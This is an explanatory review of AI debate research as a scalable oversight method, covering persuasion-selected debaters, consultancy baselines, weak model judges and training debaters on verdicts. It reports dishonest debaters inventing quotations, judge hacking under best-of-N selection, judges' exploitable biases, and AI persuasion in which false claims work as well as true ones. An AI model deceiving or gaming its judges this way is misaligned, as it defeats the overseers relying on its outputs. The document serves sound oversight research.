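Michael and colleagues could compare only two levels of debating skill, GPT-4's and people's. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested 20 AI debaters of varying skill on the same kind of question, to see how a judge's accuracy changes as debaters get better at persuading the judge. Training on verdicts rewards persuasion, so the answer helps show whether such training would also reward telling the truth.

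The questions came from QuALITY, with two answers each and the same information gap as in 2023. Debates lasted three rounds. The debaters wrote simultaneously in each round, so they could not respond to each other until the second. Each argument could have up to 150 words. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones. Consultants could write 300 words per round, which kept the total length equal to that of a debate.

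### Picking the argument most likely to win

The researchers did not retrain the debaters. Their main method, best-of-N sampling, works as follows:

1. The debater writes N versions of its argument for the round, for example 16.
2. A preference model reads each version next to a placeholder for the opponent: "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong." This model was GPT-4-Turbo, which also served as the main judge, and it could not see the story.
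3. The version that the preference model considers most likely to win goes into the debate.

In one example, the preference model scored two versions of an argument that the narrator of a story does not see a con man as a hero. It gave one a 99.98% chance of winning and the other 95.4%, so the first went into the debate. The procedure doesn't require knowing which answer is right, so developers could use it on questions that nobody can check.

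The other method was critique and refinement. A critic model that could read the story wrote several critiques of an argument, the preference model picked the most helpful one, and the debater used it to rewrite the argument. This made debaters more persuasive, but less so than best-of-N did. With GPT-4-Turbo, the gains from best-of-N levelled off at about 16 versions.

### Elo ratings as a measure of persuasiveness

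Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with the Elo ratings used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of score. A debater rated 400 points above its opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning. The reference debater, with a rating of 0, was Claude 2.1 writing a single version of each argument. GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions was rated 141, so it should beat the reference debater 69% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16 was rated −60 and should win 41% of the time.

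These ratings come from a tournament in which each debater met four opponents of similar strength. Every match covered 291 questions, and the debaters swapped sides so that neither gained from defending the easier answers. The ratings are those that best reproduce the observed win rates. Like a reward model's scores, they summarise a judge's comparisons and do not measure who was right.

Each debater also got one rating for debates on the correct side and another for debates on the incorrect side. When a model debates a copy of itself, the formula predicts judge accuracy from the gap between these two ratings. The judge should be right 64% of the time with a gap of 100 points and 76% of the time with a gap of 200. If selection makes both sides 100 points more persuasive, the gap and the predicted accuracy stay the same, so persuasiveness helps the judge only if the correct side gains more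 from it.

### Accuracy with and without an opponent

With GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions, the judges had the following accuracies:

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A judge who guesses would be right half the time, while GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. Debate closed about 60% of that gap. The human figures come from 21 judges, whom the researchers selected from 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. They made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the main test. The 60% accuracy without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same story twice.

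In the tournament, debaters with higher overall ratings almost always had a wider gap between their ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect sides. The researchers then had each model debate a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The same trend appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although the preference model had not selected arguments to persuade those judges.

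In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because consultants with the wrong answer gained more than those with the right one. Khan and colleagues think RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their defence of wrong ones.

The paper's central argument for debate is that the same pressure to persuade led to more accurate verdicts when there was an opponent and less accurate ones when there wasn't.

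The evidence from human judges is more limited. In another experiment, they were less accurate with two weaker debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. Accuracy in those GPT-4 experiments ranged from 86% to 92% in debates without judge questions. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results even though their Elo ratings differed by 139 points. The researchers conclude that different things persuade people and AI judges. An Elo rating therefore describes a debater's success with particular judges, and a developer who uses an AI judge to select debaters for people may select the wrong ones.

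Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Michael and colleagues had suggested that judges' questions might explain why debate worked in 2023 but not in 2022, and this result counts against that explanation.

Pooling the human verdicts on each debate question and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, which suggests that much of the remaining error was random. Some of that error may have come from differences in how well the debaters argued, which the researchers could not separate from differences between judges.

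### A judge who believes most consultants

Part of the contrast between debate and consultancy follows from arithmetic. Suppose the judge believes a share *c* of consultants with the right answer and a share *i* of those with the wrong one. Since each kind makes up half of the consultancies, the judge's accuracy is

(c + 1 − i) / 2

A judge who believes 90% of all consultants can be right at most 60% of the time, and only by believing every correct consultant and 80% of the incorrect ones. A judge who believes all of them is right half the time, so accuracy approaches 50% as consultants on both sides become more persuasive. Debate has no such limit, because the judge has to reject one side every time.

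In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael objects that the experiment's AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made it "way too exploitable". The fall in accuracy may be due as much to this judge as to consultancy in general. However, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Michael and two colleagues later used a judge with better-calibrated confidence and debaters trained on verdicts. They again found that accuracy improved with stronger debaters, but found no such relationship for consultants.

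The human judges were less trusting than the AI judge and gained less from debate (10 percentage points compared with 22), though their gain was still significant. In 74% of the consultancies where they chose the wrong answer, the cause was that they could not get the decisive evidence from a consultant who was hiding it. This was also the main cause of errors in 2023.

### How much of the gain came from quotations

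Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge transcripts that contained only quotations or only arguments. The judge was much more accurate with only quotations than with normal debates, and less accurate with only arguments, because debaters with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. The researchers kept the arguments because they make a transcript easier for people to read and are closer to how people use language models.

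The 2023 experiment lacked this comparison, which was made here only with an AI judge. The result matches what Parrish and colleagues found with human judges in 2022, when quotations improved accuracy and arguments added nothing. On these questions, the AI judge would have done best if two well-informed opponents had each picked passages from the story without commenting on them.

AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. Further rounds left GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy roughly unchanged and made weaker judges less accurate. A one-round debate contains no rebuttals, because both debaters write without seeing the other's argument. Most of the benefit to AI judges therefore seems to come from getting evidence for both answers rather than from rebuttals.

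The Elo ratings also partly measured the ability to find evidence. More persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters invented quotations more often. The choice of underlying model affected the ratings more than best-of-N did. Of the human judges who replied to a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Debaters become more persuasive to such judges by finding better passages, and the story usually contains better passages for the right answer. Judges who responded more to tone would reward different skills, which might not help the correct side more.

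The correct debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the wrong human verdicts in debates, judges' inattention to 25%, and a false intuition to only 5%. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. But judges rarely have strong intuitions about the plot of an unfamiliar science fiction story, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a bias toward one answer.

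### What the rules kept out of the contest

The AI judges also had biases that either side could use. In a small tournament, debaters limited to 200 or 300 words got higher ratings than the same models limited to 100, even when their arguments were not better. The researchers noticed this because critique and refinement made arguments longer, and they could not tell whether quality or length had raised the win rate, so they enforced strict word limits. AI judges also favored answers based on whether they were listed first or second, so the researchers had them judge every debate twice, with the order reversed the second time.

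These precautions make it easier to measure the quality of the arguments. But because the rules dealt with judges' preference for length before the debate began, the accuracy figures don't show whether an opponent can talk a judge out of it.

Debaters with the wrong answer sometimes conceded, which Khan and colleagues attribute to the models' training in honesty. If the wrong side always conceded, the judge would always be right, but the researchers would learn nothing about models that are willing to deceive. They put considerable effort into prompts that made concessions rarer, and chose questions with a plausible wrong answer so that debaters could make a case for it.

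Selection applies weaker pressure than training. Best-of-16 can only pick from what the model already writes, so it is unlikely to find a manipulative tactic that the model would use once in a thousand attempts. Training could make such a tactic common. When GPT-4-Base, an earlier model without RLHF, replaced the original preference model, accuracy was lower and less strongly linked to debating skill.

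Anthony Fleming repeated the experiment on a small scale as a course project, without selecting for persuasiveness, and found that debate could still be effective. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore does not seem to depend on selection. The paper claims, more specifically, that the advantage grows as debaters become more persuasive.

### Without an information gap

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions. On nine of them, it did better by answering directly or reasoning through the question alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions. Debates between GPT-4 models also did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge, on general knowledge questions. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was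 too poor at weighing arguments to benefit.

These results come from models of 2023 and early 2024, and Khan and colleagues recommended repeating the experiments with better ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate did better than consultancy on code and logic tasks for three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

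### Persuasion without an opponent in 2026

AI systems have become much more persuasive since these experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

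The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
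|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The lead over coached debaters comes from a slightly different statistical model, in which the lead before coaching was 6.0 points. In the fourth experiment, participants were asked to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

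Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar finding from earlier experiments, in which facts mattered more than personalising the message or using a larger model.

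False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when more of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that participants largely could not tell which claims were accurate.

A result like this measures how far people's opinions move, but it cannot establish how often a judge would reach the right verdict in a debate. The participants heard one side, as in consultancy, and the topics were policies with no correct answer to compare their opinions with. In a debate between two copies of the same system, an equal gain in persuasiveness for both sides leaves the verdict unchanged. AI's advantage over human persuaders also matters little there, since neither debater is human.

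The experiments are more informative about what the judge would do without an opponent. If people can't identify false claims in a chat, an opponent has to do it for them. But rebutting a false claim usually takes more words than making it. A liar who makes 37 claims in one speech may leave the honest debater room to answer only a few, and the liar, unlike the honest debater, can always invent more. Khan and colleagues restricted this tactic by limiting both debaters to 150 words and marking unverified quotations. Their results therefore apply to debates with such limits and should not be taken as evidence about debates between AI systems with no word limit.

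AI's effect on participants' opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked them again five to ten months later. This is somewhat reassuring about lasting influence on voters, but it matters little for a debate judge, who gives a verdict right after reading the arguments.

### Selecting critiques as well as answers

Khan and colleagues measured whether the judge picked the correct one of two given answers. For training, it matters more whether the answers improve. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this with best-of-N on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes an experiment matching this description to Gould and colleagues (2026).

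One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic argues against it, and in some versions the proposer replies. A weaker model, the judge, then estimates the probability that the solution is correct. In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated and Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, judged. For each problem, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500.

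They could then calculate what would happen if each player picked its best move. For each solution, the critic picks the critique that most lowers the judge's confidence, and the proposer picks the solution that does best against such critiques. The proposer therefore prepares for an actual critique, whereas Khan and colleagues' debaters prepared for a generic opponent whose argument was a placeholder. The outcome is how often the chosen solution is correct.

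Without a critic, selecting solutions to persuade the judge raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy on programming problems and proofs. This judge hacking appeared even when there were 20 or fewer solutions to choose from. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on both programming problems and proofs. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

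In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, having an opponent helped, but making the opponent more persuasive by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques added no measurable benefit overall. This complicates the 2024 finding by Khan and colleagues that more persuasive debaters were associated with more accurate verdicts. The two findings are compatible, because Khan and colleagues improved both debaters and mostly compared different underlying models, while Arcadia Alignment kept the model fixed and improved only one side's choice of arguments.

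The researchers call their result on critics inconclusive. The experiments covered 28 problems, and the estimates became noisier as selection became stronger, so small improvements could have gone unnoticed. Stronger selection helped on some programming problems, usually when the critic could find an input on which the program fails. In one case, the judge gave an incorrect program a 59% chance of being right after reading an ordinary critique, and a 0% chance after reading the best one.

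The critique in that case also contains a mistake. The problem asks how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the program gives 6 and the critique gives 4. The right answer is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge was therefore right to reject the program, even though the critic's arithmetic was wrong. But a critic can make the same kind of confident numerical claim about a correct program, and a judge who does not check it would then reject a right answer.

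A follow-up comment on the post gives another explanation for why stronger critics added so little. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably, but picking the most damaging critique helped little except on programming problems with replies. Averaging reduces the judge's random error but not its systematic error.

Best-of-N also selects separately for each problem, so it cannot show what a model learns across thousands of them. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation, because full training might favour tricks that work on the judge regardless of the question.

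## Model judges and the choice of baseline

Khan and colleagues compared debate with two baselines, consultancy and a judge who had no help. Beating the unaided judge shows that the debaters told the judge something useful, and beating consultancy shows that a second side helps, but neither result shows that debate improves on RLHF.

### Nine sets of questions

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared debate with several baselines in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system. The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced each question to a choice between the right answer and one wrong answer.

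| Type | Question sets | What only the debaters can see |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on Wikipedia articles); GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation | The story, article or explanation |
| Closed | MMLU (school and college subjects); GSM8K (school mathematics); PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles); TruthfulQA (common misconceptions); GPQA without the explanation | Nothing |
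| With images | MMMU (college-level questions) | Nothing |

Only the extractive questions have an information gap. On the others, the debaters have an advantage only if they are better than the judge at mathematics, logic or science. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, all models from 2023 and 2024. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn, and the debaters picked the most persuasive of four drafts for each turn.

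The study compared six ways of reaching an answer:

- **Direct answering without the text:** the judge sees the question and the two answers.
- **Direct answering with the text:** the judge also reads the article, which is possible only for extractive questions.
- **Consultancy:** an adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time.
- **Open consultancy:** the adviser argues for the answer it considers right.
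- **Debate:** two debaters argue for assigned answers.
- **Open debate:** one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it considers right, and the opponent has to defend the other.

### Debate against consultancy and against no help

Judges were more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy on both the extractive and the closed questions. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable:

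| Judge | Debate compared with no help, extractive | Debate compared with no help, closed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues regard the middle two rows as the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so it had little to gain from their arguments. The one favourable result on closed questions (p = 0.037) is weak evidence because it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four judges. Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly on the questions with images (p = 0.11).

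On the extractive questions, every judge did best when it could read the text, so debate recovered only some of the information the researchers had withheld. In the closed tasks, they had withheld nothing, and an argument from a stronger model added little or nothing to what the judge could work out alone.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did using a single draft instead of the best of four. Stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts, mainly on extractive questions, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY.

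A review of 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 judged wrongly suggests why arguments helped so little on closed questions. Twelve were logic puzzles, and the judge made a logical error in 11 of them. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not use the correction. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. The most frequent cause of error there, in six debates, was an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit the wrong answer. In the QuALITY experiments, by contrast, the main problem was evidence that the judge never saw.

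### Why consultancy is a poor stand-in for RLHF

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF, reasoning that in both, a non-expert has to deal with a single expert they cannot trust. Giving the consultant the wrong answer half the time represents a case where human feedback cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

Models trained with RLHF are rarely as likely to argue for a wrong answer as for a right one. When Gemini Pro 1.5 answered the closed questions itself, it was right 84% of the time. A judge who always believed it would be right just as often, but the same judge would score 50% in ordinary consultancy, where the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this even split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They say a clear win over direct answering would be strong evidence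 for debate, but they did not find one.

The judge in consultancy also sees only one case, whereas an RLHF rater sees two outputs. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tests two ways of adding the other side. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses an argument for each answer in a separate session, and the researchers average the two results. Averaging can help when a judge is usually unsure but occasionally finds an argument too convincing to doubt. In double consultancy, the judge reads both arguments together. This is closer to a preference comparison, and it was the strongest of the paper's baselines.

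Even double consultancy differs from RLHF, because it guarantees that exactly one of the two answers is right. A model that is right 84% of the time and answers a question twice would give one right and one wrong answer only 27% of the time (2 × 0.84 × 0.16), assuming the two attempts are independent. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the share would be lower. In the other pairs, the rater's choice depends on something other than correctness, such as tone, length or the quality of the explanation.

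Both differences make consultancy easier to beat than RLHF would be. But Kenton and colleagues also made it harder to beat in one respect by letting their judges question the consultant but not the debaters, whereas an RLHF rater normally can't ask questions.

Consultancy is a better model of how people use a chatbot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says consultancy can induce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice.

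### Letting the adviser choose

Open consultancy removes the forced lying by letting the model choose which answer to defend. Fabien Roger proposed it in 2024, and Kenton and colleagues approximated it with existing data by keeping, for each question, the consultancy in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. They selected the protagonist in open debate the same way. The chosen answers were right on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images.

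With this change, debate lost much of its lead. On extractive questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

The overall figures hide a large difference in what happened when the adviser was wrong. Judges were about as likely to believe an open consultant who had chosen the wrong answer as one who had chosen the right answer. In open debate, they accepted somewhat fewer right choices but rejected many more wrong ones. Two imaginary judges show why accuracy alone can't settle which method is better for training:

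| | Judge in open consultancy | Judge in open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer | 90% | 80% |
| Accepts a wrong answer | 90% | 40% |
| Accuracy if 84% of answers are right | 77% | 77% |

The first judge's verdicts reward wrong answers as often as right ones, so they provide no training signal for accuracy. Its 77% comes entirely from the consultant's existing ability. With the second judge, a right answer is twice as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes replacing judge accuracy with the agent score difference, which is the difference between the rewards an agent receives for arguing for the true answer and for the false one. The gap between the two acceptance rates in the table is a simple version of this measure, and it doesn't require assuming how often a consultant would lie.

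The result for open consultancy has two limits. Consultants who chose wrongly usually faced harder questions, which the judge would also find harder. Kenton and colleagues also reused their earlier transcripts, so the consultants did not really choose a side. Their instructions assigned them one and said that winning mattered more than complete honesty.

### The verdict as a reward label

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the critic choose its position as well. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, and a critic reads it and says whether it is right. The critic may agree with the proposer, so neither has to argue for a position it rejects. A weaker model then judges the solution correct or incorrect, and that label could serve directly as the reward in training.

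Judges saw increasing amounts of material across four conditions. In the simplest, the one closest to ordinary RLAIF, they saw only the problem and the solution. Consultancy added the proposer's defence of the solution. A shortened debate replaced the defence with the critic's opening statement, and a full debate had two rounds of speeches from both sides. Judges saw the whole problem and solution in every condition, so there was no information gap.

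The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer from examples how to transform a coloured grid. Hidden tests or an exact match with the correct grid determined whether a solution was right. The accuracies below follow from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Full debate | Critic's own accuracy |
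|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 75.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairs, where the critic was 11 to 15 percentage points more accurate than a judge that saw only the solution. It made no significant difference in the last two, where the critic was at best slightly more accurate than that judge, so the judge had little to gain from the critic's arguments.

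Most of the judges' mistakes were accepting wrong solutions. In consultancy, these made up 82%, 96% and 92% of the errors in the first three pairs, and 75% and 56% in the last two. For the Gemini pair, 45 of the 120 solutions were wrong. The judge accepted 22 of those in consultancy and 10 in debate. It rejected one of the 75 right solutions in consultancy and none in debate. If the judge's verdicts were used as a reward, the gap between how often right and wrong solutions were rewarded would be 50 percentage points in consultancy and 78 in debate.

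Elasky and colleagues consider endorsing a bad solution more harmful than rejecting a good one, because the endorsement teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the rejection only withholds a reward. That holds for scattered mistakes, but a judge who always rejected one kind of correct solution would teach the model to avoid solutions of that kind.

### When the judge checks the critic

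A better critic is useful only if the judge examines the criticism. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself before reaching a correct verdict. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge had done so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less when it had a critic. Both tended to summarise the critic's view as testimony.

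In one programming problem, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the proposer's program printed 4. The critic pointed to this input, though it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The gpt-oss judge then wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for 0. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

In one successful case, the critic argued that a program for building trees allowed impossible totals. The Qwen judge worked out the argument for itself and found a three-node example, which neither debater had tested, that made the program fail.

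Elasky and colleagues therefore conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone and the judge verifies what the critic says. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from the data whether either is enough alone. Five pairs is also a small sample, and nobody checked the behaviour reviews against human ones.

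Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement. In every pair, full and shortened debates had accuracies within about one percentage point of each other, which agrees with Kenton and colleagues' study, where extra rounds had no effect. Rebuttals may still matter in training, where the prospect of a critic's reply might change what the proposer writes.

### A better baseline and a smaller lead

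Elasky and colleagues also varied the judge, which shows how much debate's lead depends on the baseline. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. It penalises a judge that accepts every solution. If 74% of solutions are right, that judge has 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to build its own check. The researchers removed these parts in a simpler version, and also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model used for the debaters:

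| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Smaller judge, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Larger judge, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Larger judge, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

The leads were calculated from unrounded scores, and the last is not statistically significant. Debate's score hardly changed, while consultancy's rose with each improvement to the judge. About half of the original lead came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse at assessing a solution alone. A judge told to write its own check could invent a bug in a correct program. Simpler instructions are not always better, since they lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every condition.

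Extra computing power did not explain the lead. Elasky and colleagues ran a second consultant, which wrote and defended a separate solution. This did not significantly improve the larger Qwen pair's macro-F1 (0.695 to 0.717), and it lowered the smaller pair's from 0.694 to 0.638. The judge labelled each solution right or wrong instead of choosing between them, so the test was not a preference comparison. The researchers say their baselines approximate RLAIF labelling, while a full RLHF system may also include preference comparisons and a learned reward model.

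A faulty answer key can also distort the comparison. In the team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to ambiguous tasks and broken tests. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, so many of those solutions may have been reasonable.

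### What a model judge can show about people

Model judges make large experiments possible. Kenton and colleagues used about five million model calls. Researchers can also reuse transcripts, so Elasky and colleagues could give the same ones to a stronger judge or change one part of the judge's instructions. Human judges cost far more and can't judge the same case twice without remembering it.

A model judge may not make the same errors as a person. In Kenton and colleagues' study, judges often favoured an answer because of whether it came first or second, and did so more in debates than in the other conditions. Randomising the order of the answers keeps this bias from favouring the correct or the incorrect answer overall. Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its abilities would suggest, which may reflect a preference for text from their own family of models. That preference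 gives neither debater an advantage if both are copies of one model.

Asking the judges to reason before answering either had no effect on their accuracy or reduced it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the weaker judges' own reasoning displaced the better reasoning in the transcript. They also suspect that the judges had been trained to answer questions directly but not to weigh two opposing arguments, and they suggest training models to judge debates. If they are right, the poor results on closed questions may partly reflect the judges' unfamiliarity with the task, and human judges might gain more from the same debates.

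People might also gain less from debate than model judges do, as they did in Khan and colleagues' study. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people gained more. Tests with weak model judges also can't show whether a person could follow an argument from a system much more capable than any human, which Kenton and colleagues call a key uncertainty.

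Elasky and colleagues' test of the critic is easier to repeat with human judges. Researchers can ask people to assess solutions without help, measure whether the critic is more accurate than they are, and then see whether people check its objections. This requires problems with known answers, and a critic that outperforms people on those may not do so on questions that nobody can check.

A model would judge most debates in RLAIF and in Irving and colleagues' plan to train a model that imitates human verdicts. The model judge's biases would then be part of the training signal. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues trained debaters on that signal, so their debaters had not learned what the judges would reward.

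## Training debaters on the judge's verdict

Training on verdicts changes the model itself, unlike best-of-N selection. The first attempts, in 2023 and 2024, used QuALITY and taught models to argue for answers the researchers had assigned. Two projects in 2026 trained models to produce the answers as well.

### Claude 2 as debater and judge

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions before a judge that could not read the story. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote one opening argument without seeing the other's. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story.

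Each debater's reward was the judge's logit for that debater's answer minus its logit for the other answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. With two options, the conversion is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the judge gives answer A 73% and answer B 27%, the logits differ by about 1, so A's debater receives +1 and B's debater −1. At 90%, the rewards are about +2.2 and −2.2. A debater therefore gains by making the judge more confident in that debater's answer, even when the winner stays the same.

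The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training. Radhakrishnan trained the judge in parallel on 1,586 questions with known answers. On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures all average over the same mix of weaker and stronger debaters, so the improvement came from the judge. Radhakrishnan found no clear link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, and suspected the models were not yet capable enough to show one.

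### Turning verdicts into preference pairs

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find such a link a year later. They used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, as the debater and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They first trained the judge on human verdicts from the QuALITY experiments of 2023 and 2024, because the untrained version was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

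They trained the debater with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO compares the model in training with a copy of the original and gives each output a score:

score = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original)

As with a reward model, training fits these scores to the recorded preferences using the Bradley–Terry formula. Arnesen and colleagues set β to 0.5. Suppose the new model is twice as likely as the original to write one speech and half as likely to write another. The scores then differ by 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, and the formula gives a 67% probability that the judge prefers the first speech.

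A debate verdict compares speakers who defend different answers, but this method needs two speeches in defence of the same answer. The researchers obtained them as follows:

1. Two copies of the model debate, and the researchers pick one side as the target.
2. Whenever the target's turn comes, the model writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each.
3. After two rounds there are four endings. The judge states its confidence in the target's answer at each one.
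4. The reward for a speech is the judge's average confidence over the endings that follow from it.

Each such debate yields three pairs, one from the first round and two from the second. Standard DPO would record only which speech in a pair did better. Arnesen and colleagues also kept the size of the difference by multiplying the rewards by 7 for debate and applying the Bradley–Terry formula. If one speech leads to an average confidence of 70% and the other to 50%, the training target is σ(7 × 0.2), or an 80% preference for the first.

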